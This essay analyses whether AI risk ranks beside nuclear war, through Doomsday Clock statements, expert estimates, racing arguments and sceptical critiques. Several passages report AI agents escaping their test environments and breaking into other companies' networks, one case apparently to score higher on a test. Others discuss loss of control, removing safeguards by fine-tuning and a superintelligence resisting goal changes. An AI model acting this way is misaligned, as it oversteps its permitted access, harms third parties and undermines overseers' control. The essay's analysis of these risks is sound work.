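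Counting by weapon has one merit. It identifies a remedy that would always work, because without nuclear weapons no faulty machine or misled official could start a nuclear war. Comparing worlds, however, identifies too many contributors. A faulty computer chip caused false alarms in 1980, but nobody proposes adding chips to the threats the Clock counts. A contributor should be counted only if it raises the risk substantially, and the extra half a percentage point in the example could in reality be a hundredth of a point or five points.

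The comparison is the better rule for deciding what to do about AI, though, because it estimates what would change if people used AI differently. The Board also needs that rule for climate change. Holz agreed with Shapira that climate change alone, on the timescales they were discussing, is not at the level of a full nuclear war, but argued that it makes the other risks worse. If the Board counts climate change partly because it might cause wars, then to be consistent it should also count AI when AI helps to cause one.

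### What the statements leave out

So far AI has contributed to dangers that people already knew about. Shapira's main concern is a superintelligent AI that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe itself. He told Holz that he did not think the Board had ever explicitly acknowledged the risk of misalignment, and that readers had been given less than they deserved.

He is right about the word and nearly right about the idea. The Board has mentioned existential risk from AI, mostly as speculation or as something other people fear. But it has not explained how an AI system might become misaligned, or asked governments to do anything about it.

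Holz answered that the Board certainly discusses misalignment. "We may not explicitly list it", he said, but it is one reason the Board describes AI as a growing concern. He said the statements will probably become more specific over the years. He also argued that the alignment problem motivates the Board's calls for regulation and guardrails, but added, "At least that's what I have in mind when I read this document." When Shapira pressed him, he offered to reread the statement.

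The qualification matters because other readers cannot know what Holz has in mind. The two requests about AI in the 2026 statement concern military systems and biological threats. A government could fully grant both without doing anything to keep a superintelligent system under control.

He gave a better reason for the omission when he explained Bronson's remark. The Board had debated whether "AI risk" meant a multiplier of many possible dangers or only the scenario in which a superintelligent system takes over. It tried to compare that scenario with nuclear war over the next decade or two. He said that nuclear war has a history to reason from, whereas AI is surrounded by a "cloud of uncertainty". The Board also announces only one number, which leaves little room for nuance, and it tries to avoid predictions.

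This argument would be more persuasive if the Board had treated mirror life the same way. That danger is also hypothetical, but the Board described it and asked for measures to prevent it. The Board could have discussed misalignment too, even if only to say that its members disagreed.

In further defence, Holz said that the Board treats all its dangers equally "because they're all equally a concern". But later in the same conversation he ranked them, calling nuclear risk "much more present" than the risk from AI. The Bulletin's press release for the 2026 setting, *Doomsday Clock Moves Closer to Midnight as Global Existential Threats Worsen* (Starkey, 2026), only lists AI among the factors, so readers cannot tell whether the Board fears that AI will cause a catastrophe itself or make other threats worse.

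### Holz's own estimates

Holz is personally more alarmed about AI than the Board has been in anything it has published. Shapira asked him how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligent, unaligned AI by 2050, and put the chance himself at about 50 per cent. Holz said he would probably end up at 10 or 20 per cent, "with big uncertainties", but was open to a much higher figure. He thought his number would have been different five years earlier.

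This was an estimate of losing control, not of extinction. Shapira later restated it as a chance of misaligned AI killing everybody, and Holz did not object to the wording. But shortly before, Holz had said he was "more fuzzy" about what would happen after people could no longer turn such a system off, and that he would not claim it meant doom. His estimate of the chance that civilisation would end from any cause, over roughly a century, was a wide distribution with its peak around 30 or 40 per cent, perhaps up to 50. One can't subtract the AI figure from that total to find the risk from nuclear war, because the two figures concern different events over different periods.

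The Board has not adopted any of these numbers, and Holz distinguished his own views from its consensus. At least one colleague seems to go further than Holz. Wolfsthal endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as "a compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. When Shapira asked Holz whether he basically agreed, Holz said yes, but he then connected only the call for governments to act with the Board's statement. Campaigners who rank AI with nuclear war can therefore cite individual members for support, but not the Board as a whole.

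In September 2026 Holz compared AI with the power of the atom. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported this under a headline in which a Doomsday Clock expert warns that AI is the atomic bomb of our time. The bomb comparison is 凤凰网's own. The article attributes a milder claim to Holz, that AI is a new and extraordinarily powerful technology, as the power of the atom once was. It credits the interview to unnamed American media of 25 September, so his words there are a translation.

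When asked about researchers who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10 per cent, Holz replied that the world could finally begin to discuss these risks, but he did not adopt their figure. Physicists' discoveries about the atom led to power stations as well as warheads, but the comparison does not settle what kind of danger AI is. A very powerful technology may be a threat in itself, make other threats worse, or do both.

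### Connections that nobody authorised

According to Biddle, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI systems had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. The systems had gone beyond their intended test environments. They were agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one.

The physical part of the Board's 2024 premise still holds. Software needs devices to act through, and getting into a company's computers is a long way from launching a missile. But the Board had expected dangerous links to come from bad human decisions to put AI in control of something. In these incidents, the agents connected themselves to the outside networks while doing a task, without anyone deciding that they should.

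Bad human decisions were still to blame, since people built the agents, set the tasks and failed to contain the agents. But if "bad human decisions" covers every failure to foresee what an agent might do, the phrase no longer helps anyone decide what to avoid. In 2024 the obvious precaution was not to connect AI to important systems. Since the break-ins, the operators of those systems also have to defend them against agents that nobody has connected to them.

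Biddle thinks the reaction to the disclosures has been excessive. He compares the tests to a demonstration of a guided missile that veers off course after humans launch it, and objects that people in the industry then treated the incidents as a sign that the machines had bad intentions. He thinks the episode with the Chinese ship deserves more attention. He may well be right about intentions, but an agent that breaks into other people's computers because this helps with its task is alarming whether or not it has anything like malice.

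In February 2024, Bronson was not yet convinced that AI was more than a tool under individuals' control, but for a time during these tests it was not under their control. The break-ins show that loss of control has happened on a small scale. They fall far short of an existential catastrophe, and they do not confirm Holz's figure of 10 to 20 per cent, which concerns superintelligent systems that people can no longer stop. Whether an agent could get from a corporate server to something that kills people in large numbers depends partly on how capable agents become, and partly on how well laboratories, power grids and armed forces protect their networks.

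## Arguments that AI belongs beside nuclear war

People who rank AI with nuclear war usually point to how many people it could kill, how worried its makers are, or how hard companies and countries are racing to build it. Campaigners tend to combine these arguments, but they have different premises and would prove different things.

### The argument from scale

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a sentence of 22 words with several hundred signatures. The statement says the world should work to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

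The argument is that AI could cause human extinction, and that any danger of that size deserves the attention governments owe to the worst dangers they already recognise, so AI deserves that attention too. It does not address how likely extinction is, how AI would cause it or what anyone should do, and the organisers left these questions out on purpose. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with Mecklin in the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories did not necessarily agree on the threat or the remedy, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, thought that a list of 30 interventions would dilute the message.

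The argument for ranking AI beside nuclear war does not depend on a high probability of catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 8 million expected deaths, which would justify a large effort to prevent it even though extinction would almost certainly not happen. A critic therefore has to show that the chance is negligible, not just small. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of something that has never happened, and people could use the same reasoning to demand priority for many other imagined disasters.

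A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, describes in Scientific American how a team of three sceptics tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. They considered whether AI could cause extinction, not just the collapse of society, through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They did not consider whether it would try. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out. This counts against confident predictions of extinction, but the 2023 statement contains no such prediction.

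Nuclear war might also fail the RAND team's standard, since it could wreck civilisation and still leave many people alive. The statement places extinction from AI beside nuclear war of any size. If AI could cause extinction, it belongs in a worse class than most nuclear wars. It may still belong beside nuclear war if it could cause only lesser disasters, but that claim needs a separate argument.

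The Center for AI Safety's own publicity went further than the signatories had. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that both dangers deserve priority, not that they are equally large. In the same release, Hendrycks said that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort on AI. The Center's *AI Risk* is less positive about that record, stating that the world narrowly avoided nuclear war more than a dozen times, on several occasions because one individual intervened. If so, reducing the risk from AI would require a better effort than the world made on nuclear weapons.

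The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. Some knew the nuclear side of the comparison well, such as Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, and Christine Parthemore, who runs a centre on strategic weapons. Martin Rees also signed, as did Eric Horvitz, whom the Bulletin later elected to its Board of Sponsors. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the comparison as one that only computer scientists find plausible, though a few signatures do not show what most nuclear experts think.

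The sentence names pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change, which the Bulletin has considered in setting its Clock since 2007. Neither the statement nor the press release gives a reason. Hostility between AI and climate campaigners probably doesn't explain the omission, because the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed. The organisers may have wanted examples that could plausibly kill most of humanity within months or years, or that American politicians of both parties accept as dangers. The words "such as" also mean that the list was not meant to be complete. Some readers added climate change themselves. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* quotes a critic who objected to putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics".

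### The argument from expert warning

One argument is that the makers of a technology see its dangers first, and that outsiders have good reason to believe them when their warnings go against their own interests. Hendrycks drew the parallel with the bomb in the press release, calling for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the weapon existed.

In a Forbes column, *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) begins the parallel between AI and nuclear weapons in 1939, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to develop a bomb before Germany did. Posner thinks the Manhattan Project's scientists could see science moving faster than society's ability to set limits, but felt powerless to impose any. Szilard helped to start the project and later tried to restrain it, and several of today's AI companies have founders in a similar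 position.

| Who | What they did | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat, late 1944 | Left Los Alamos and kept his reasons private | No part in a bomb that Germany's failure had made unnecessary |
| James Franck's committee, June 1945 | Sent a secret report to the Secretary of War | No surprise attack on Japan; international control |
| Leo Szilard and 69 others, July 1945 | Signed a petition to President Truman | No use of the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms |
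| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Left Google | Freedom to talk about AI's dangers |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Left Anthropic and posted his reasons online | An end to the race between companies |
| Yoshua Bengio, October 2026 | Published an appeal to AI company staff | Departures by employees who put safety first |

The physicists understood what they were warning about far better than AI researchers do. Szilard dated his petition 17 July 1945, the day after the first nuclear test. By then nobody on the project doubted that the bomb worked, and they disagreed about what to do with it. AI researchers are mainly warning about systems that don't exist yet, and they disagree about whether those systems will be dangerous, so an outsider has to decide which experts to trust. Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 that scientists and policy experts differed significantly on whether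 superintelligence would ever arrive, and that the Science and Security Board had discussed those differences.

Franck's committee also differed from Coxon in having secret knowledge of the danger itself. Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, had inside information about people's beliefs rather than about the machines, and he published his warning on social media. According to The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press are more frightened in private.

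AI companies sometimes know things about their systems that outsiders cannot. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the networks of Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody outside could have predicted this from the public record alone. Disclosures like this support the argument better than resignations do, because other people can examine what happened.

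The departures had different causes as well. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when he learned that Germany had given up on building one. Hinton did not leave Google in protest at the company, which he said had acted responsibly. Coxon did leave in protest, while the race he objected to was still under way. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic had but was racing anyway. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no job at a frontier company to give up. In his appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he asks other people to give up such jobs.

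Suspicion about motives applies mostly to the AI warnings. Goudarzi (2023), reporting on the extinction statement for the Bulletin, called it "yet another warning" from the industry. Her article cited the linguist Emily Bender, who accused AI companies of warning of a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. The physicists had no product to sell, whereas a chief executive who calls AI as powerful as the bomb is also advertising it. This is a fair reason to discount what chief executives say, but a weak reason to discount Coxon, who had just given up his job and insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt, or the university professors who signed the statement in 2023.

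Selection bias is a harder objection to answer. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A colleague added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. But Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so their alarm may be why they joined rather than something they learned there. The Manhattan Project recruited physicists to beat Germany, not because they feared the bomb, so the later doubts of Franck's committee are stronger evidence.

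Even the strongest expert warning can only show that a danger is worth investigating. Hubinger's percentage is a personal judgement that he cannot derive from his experiments, and putting it beside other experts' figures does not produce a measurement. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25 per cent, but for a much broader range of bad outcomes that included severe job losses.

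### The argument from racing

The third argument is that rivals all build a dangerous technology, even though each would prefer that nobody had it, because each is more afraid of being the only one without it. Hendrycks told Fox News, in *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, that AI could pose a risk of extinction partly "because we're currently locked in an AI arms race".

Much depends on what a rival expects to gain by winning. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one company or country under two assumptions.

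| Outcome | Winning is worth the danger | Winning is too dangerous to be worth it |
|---|---|---|
| It builds and the rival holds back | Best | Second |
| Both hold back | Second | Best |
| Both build | Third | Third |
| It holds back and the rival builds | Worst | Worst |

The middle column shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever its rival does. A promise to hold back therefore means little unless someone can enforce it. The right-hand column shows an assurance game, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. Reliable information about the rival might then be enough to stop the race.

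Nuclear weapons are usually closer to the middle column, because a state that has the only bomb is safer and more powerful. An AI system that nobody can control would endanger its owner too. In the extreme case, where anyone's superintelligence would kill everyone, winning the race would be no better than losing it, so nobody who believed this would have a reason to race. The people who do race must therefore think the danger is smaller, or that they would be more careful than their rivals. The racing argument for AI differs most from the nuclear one in this respect, and the difference gives some hope, because evidence of danger could change what the racers want, and not only what they can do without being punished.

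Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but events that month were more mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, so one competitor could stop for a while without waiting for the others. He also said that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

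On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. Still, people who are ahead of their competitors rarely ask for ways to slow down, so the request is good evidence that many of them feel unable to stop alone.

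A race can also continue after the reason for it is gone. The American bomb project began as a race with Germany, but almost no one besides Rotblat left when it became clear that the race was over. AI companies can at least see one another's products, though they know less about unreleased ones.

The argument about racing explains why people might build a dangerous technology despite their fears. Racing alone does not make AI dangerous, since companies also race to build telephones, so placing AI beside nuclear war also requires the argument from scale or some other evidence of danger.

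### The Nobel laureates in Rome

The most prominent group to make the racing argument met from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome. The Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated the meeting together with a doctors' organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The Vatican hosted it. Pugwash, the movement of scientists against nuclear weapons that Rotblat helped to found, describes itself as an organising partner in its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

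More than 200 people took part in the meeting that produced the Rome Declaration. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that they included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, and Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, adds AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reports differ on how many signed the declaration. Adibuah (2026), in *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*, puts the number at more than 200, while a caption in the Bulletin's report by Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin mentions over a dozen laureates. Both can be true, but the meeting's authority comes mainly from the smaller group of laureates.

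The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that, with a nuclear arms race already worsening, "we are embarking on an equally dangerous AI race". It asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible. It says nobody should start fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless somebody can monitor and halt it. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and control.

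"Equally dangerous" is the strongest claim in the declaration, and the participants hardly argue for it. The harms they list are shorter decision times in a nuclear crisis, cyber attacks, false information, and job losses that sharpen competition between nuclear-armed states. Nearly all of these make nuclear war more likely or weaken the response to other dangers, so they support calling AI a threat multiplier. Only the passage about self-improvement deals with AI that people cannot control. Clarke also reports that "equally dangerous" already appeared in materials the organisers prepared for the conference, so the participants endorsed the comparison rather than working it out over the three days.

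A year earlier, about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts at the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) in Chicago had written that "only one challenge", nuclear war, could end civilisation in an afternoon. The two declarations do not strictly contradict each other, since a slower danger can be just as large. But the emphasis shifted a long way in a year, and the Rome text does not explain what had changed to make the two races equal.

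The organisers used the comparison for their own purposes. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, said that the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "cannot be reversed" and that the world therefore had to eliminate nuclear weapons. She treated AI as a new reason to pursue a longstanding aim. Her view also fits poorly with the declaration, because a treaty on integration makes sense only if governments can still limit integration. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence could sign the same text for the opposite reason, to give warnings about AI the moral authority of the campaign against nuclear weapons.

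The Bulletin had a larger formal role in the 2025 meeting in Chicago than in the 2026 meeting in Rome. It co-hosted the Chicago meeting, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), and its president and Holz sat on the organising committee that the Nobel Laureate Assembly lists. Neither IPPNW nor Pugwash named the Bulletin as an organiser in 2026. Mecklin went to Rome to report on the assembly, the Bulletin put the declaration on its website, and Holz spoke at the signing. ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* introduces him as the founder of a laboratory on existential risk at the University of Chicago, rather than as chair of the Science and Security Board. He said it was a time of "unprecedented danger", but that people could do plenty to make themselves safer from both nuclear weapons and AI. The Board has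 never declared the nuclear and AI races equally dangerous.

### Citing the Clock

Campaigners have an obvious reason to cite the Doomsday Clock, since a cause linked to it gets some of the attention the Clock receives each year. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, then a member of the Board, said that for one day a year the Clock produces thousands of newspaper stories about existential threats.

The Future of Life Institute, which later funded some of the Bulletin's journalism on AI, called AI an existential threat in January 2017. In *Doomsday Clock*, an article on the institute's website, Davey (2017) wrote that "the existential threats of climate change, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, and biotechnology continue to grow". Davey presented AI as an existential threat already, whereas the Board had written only that the risks from autonomous machines could become existential in the coming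 decades. The difference is visible in his article, which quotes Bronson on the existential threats of "nuclear weapons and climate change" but has no similar quotation about AI.

A year later, Davey (2018), in *Rewinding the Doomsday Clock*, was much more accurate. He attributed the move to nuclear tension, climate change and a loss of trust in institutions, and described cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and synthetic biology as emerging risks. This matches that year's statement, in which the Board did not name AI. On this evidence, the institute did not habitually exaggerate.

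The Bulletin's leaders have sometimes given readers reason to think it ranks AI with nuclear war. In May 2023 *Newsweek* published an article that Bronson co-wrote, with the headline "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be hers. Campaigners had less reason to repeat what she said nine months later, that the Bulletin was not yet convinced AI was an existential threat.

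The Board has included AI in the opening text of its statements since 2025, so campaigners can now fairly cite the Board for the view that AI is among the serious dangers facing the world. But they cannot cite the 85 seconds as a measure of that danger, because the Board does not specify how much each danger contributes to that figure.

Citing the Clock alongside AI researchers' warnings also risks counting the same evidence twice. According to Bronson, the Bulletin paid attention to AI partly because people in the industry were so alarmed about it. Campaigners who present the Clock as independent support for those people's warnings are therefore partly citing the same alarm again.

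## Arguments against comparing AI with nuclear weapons

People object to the nuclear comparison for three reasons. Some think AI is not a catastrophic risk. Others think it is, but that it would cause harm differently from nuclear war and need different remedies. A third group finds the comparison too mild, because an advanced AI system, unlike a bomb, might have aims of its own. Showing that the comparison is flawed therefore does not show whether AI is more or less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

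### Geist's review of *Superintelligence*

In August 2015 the Bulletin published a long review of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The reviewer, Edward Moore Geist, a historian on a nuclear security fellowship at Stanford University, argued against the idea that AI might be worse than nuclear weapons. Transcend Media Service's *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) reprints the review.

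Geist summarizes Bostrom's argument in four steps. First, a machine about as intelligent as a person could start improving itself and become far more intelligent than people within "minutes, hours, or days". Second, it would then be so good at strategy, hacking and manipulation that nobody could switch it off. Third, its goal need not be sensible, because nearly any degree of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the whole Earth into paperclips. Fourth, it would resist any change to its goal, so its builders would have only one chance to get the goal right.

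Geist answered with the history of AI research. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built a program called the General Problem Solver, hoping that a few powerful methods of inference would be enough for superhuman intelligence. It solved puzzles that its users had specified completely, but it was poor at practical problems, which are rarely so well specified. In the 1970s researchers concluded that a program's knowledge mattered far more than its method of reasoning. Geist inferred that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining its own reasoning. Adding knowledge would not be enough either, because mathematicians showed in the 1980s that answering even a simple question from a store of knowledge could take exponentially long in the worst case. He thought human-level AI was possible, but expected diminishing returns to prevent any sudden leap beyond it.

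Much of Geist's argument has not held up. He wrote that AI researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much evidence of intelligence, and that neural networks had yet to reason as some older programs did. Neural networks now write software, prove important new theorems and work for hours on a task without help. The lesson about knowledge was sound, but models could absorb knowledge from enormous amounts of text, so programmers did not have to enter it. Models have also become much better by reasoning for longer, which the researchers of the 1970s would not have expected. The mathematical limits still rule out a perfect reasoner, but they apply to people too, so they don't rule out one that outperforms humans. Diminishing returns are real, but they slow progress rather than stop it as long as companies can keep multiplying their computing power.

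Geist also ridiculed a scenario in which a machine works out how proteins fold and uses the knowledge to build tiny weapons. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of proteins' shapes in 2020, but the weapons remain fictional. His objection that invention takes repeated experiments and failures, however clever the inventor, still holds for the rest of the scenario.

Another of Geist's arguments draws on EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own concepts, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. But Lenat eventually had to limit its ability to modify itself, because some of the changes damaged it. Geist inferred that any machine able to invent new concepts would risk changing what its goals meant, so nobody could count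 on a friendly machine staying friendly. He used this against Bostrom's proposed solution, but it also gives anyone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway a reason to worry more.

Geist's denial applied only to superintelligence. He thought ordinary AI could threaten human survival by making familiar dangers "faster, cheaper, and more deadly", which is close to what the Board wrote in 2024. The Bulletin also published the opposing view. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied to the sceptic Michael Shermer that his arguments had little to do with the problems AI safety researchers study.

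CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, dismisses fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as a 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence, but a list of them leaves out the warnings that came true, so it cannot show how often warnings are wrong.

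### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

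Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that others treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, people and organisations decide whether to use them, and industries slowly rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. Their argument applies Geist's point about experiments and failures to an entire society.

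*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that many readers accept the economic argument but not the views on safety. It calls for governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. The paper also warns that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse.

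Resilience is a convincing answer to fraud or hacking, where early attacks teach people how to stop later ones, but it is much less convincing for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. Slow adoption by the rest of society also does not protect against harm during a developer's internal tests, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' networks.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control AI safely without aligning it, and that some risks are speculative enough to put aside. *AI is not normal technology*, written about a year after the original essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true. That wish may explain why some people read the essay, but it doesn't show that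 the essay is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position had shifted somewhat by 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and described alignment as one of many defences. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat with better models, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

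The two rejected the idea of a fast takeoff in 2025, and they now study one way it might happen. The original essay claimed only to describe the median outcome, so this is less of a retreat than it may seem. But it leaves them closer to their critics than the titles suggest. Both sides agree that AI that rapidly improves itself would not be normal, but they disagree about how likely such AI is and how much it would change the world outside the laboratory.

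### Nuclear winter

In February 2024 Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. The explosions and fires of a nuclear war would kill many people within hours. Smoke from burning cities might then kill more by blocking sunlight, cooling the climate and ruining harvests for years, which scientists call nuclear winter.

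*Today's AI Threat*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to the 2023 statement on extinction on the grounds that it equates AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. The paper argues that this kind of all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. It describes AI instead as a disruption to global systems, in which one failure leads to others in ways that are complex and hard to predict. It argues that this disruption has already begun, citing disinformation, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake images and recordings that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

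The article's comparison changes where to look for the danger of AI, but it does not make AI less dangerous. A famine after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions, many of them in countries that nobody had attacked. A government that took the article seriously would pay more attention to public information and the health of its institutions than to a single machine.

The comparison with nuclear winter is weakest on cause and effect. The physics by which smoke would block sunlight and cool the Earth is well understood, although scientists dispute the amounts. No mechanism as well understood connects polarisation to the end of civilisation. Nuclear winter would also begin with a war, which governments can try to prevent, whereas there is no single moment at which disinformation could set off a collapse. Finally, the comparison is of little use to people who mainly fear losing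 control of a superintelligent system, a fear Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack treat as hype.

### Four differences from the bomb

Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons in their Bulletin article *AI and the A-bomb*, and consider the differences more significant. Most of the differences concern how hard AI is to control. Each difference needs checking for whether it makes AI less dangerous than the bomb or only harder to govern, because critics often present such lists as evidence that AI is less dangerous.

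Physicists understood how a nuclear explosion works before they made one. In 1942 some of them worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, recalled thinking that if the risk was real, nobody must ever make the bomb, according to Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. Physicists could work out from known physics that it would not happen. AI companies have no equivalent calculation, because nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. This gap in understanding makes accidents more likely and control harder, since a regulator cannot set a limit on something that nobody knows how to measure. It also means the worst fears may be exaggerated, but that possibility does not protect anyone if they are not.

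Governments built the first bombs in secret, while companies build AI to sell it. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. Selling AI lowers one kind of danger, because millions of users find faults that a secret project might miss. Critics can also argue in public, whereas wartime secrecy kept the doubts of the Manhattan Project's scientists from voters. A government can fine or close a company on its territory, which it cannot do to another state's weapons laboratory. But companies profit from releasing products quickly and keep their unreleased models to themselves, and dozens of firms in many countries are harder to supervise than one laboratory.

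A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The reactors, fuel and centrifuges for making them are large, and intelligence agencies can usually notice when they cross a border. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy, and the owner of a stolen model still has the original. Klyman and Piliero add that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. Copying makes control harder and raises the danger of misuse by putting a capable model within reach of more people, as Bill Joy feared in 2000.

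The training of advanced models is easier to restrict because it takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But Hatz notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, that inspectors would find chips harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive. Restrictions on chips also do little to control a model after its release.

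The last difference is that a warhead is only a weapon, while AI has many uses, most of them harmless. The average AI product is therefore far less likely to kill anyone than the average warhead, but the harmless uses don't make AI's worst case any less severe. Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can check whether enrichment has passed a fairly clear limit. No such limit separates peaceful from harmful AI. A ban on advanced AI would also take away something that ordinary people use, which nuclear disarmament would not.

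In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn conclude that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite the differences, because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. She is right, but her argument defends the comparison only as a guide to policy, since someone can learn a great deal from nuclear treaties without believing that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

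### Whether AI's aims make it worse than a bomb

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the passage. The long-term question does not arise for a nuclear warhead, which does not act to get itself launched.

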